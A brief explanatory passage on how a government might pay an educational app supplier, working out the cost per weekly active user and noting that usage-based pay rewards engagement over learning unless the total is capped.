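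If a government pays €50 for every eligible pupil and 19 percent use the app each week, it pays about €260 per weekly user. Paying only for active accounts would free money for coaching. But the supplier would then earn more whenever pupils used the app more, whether or not they learned anything, so the contract would need to cap the total payment.
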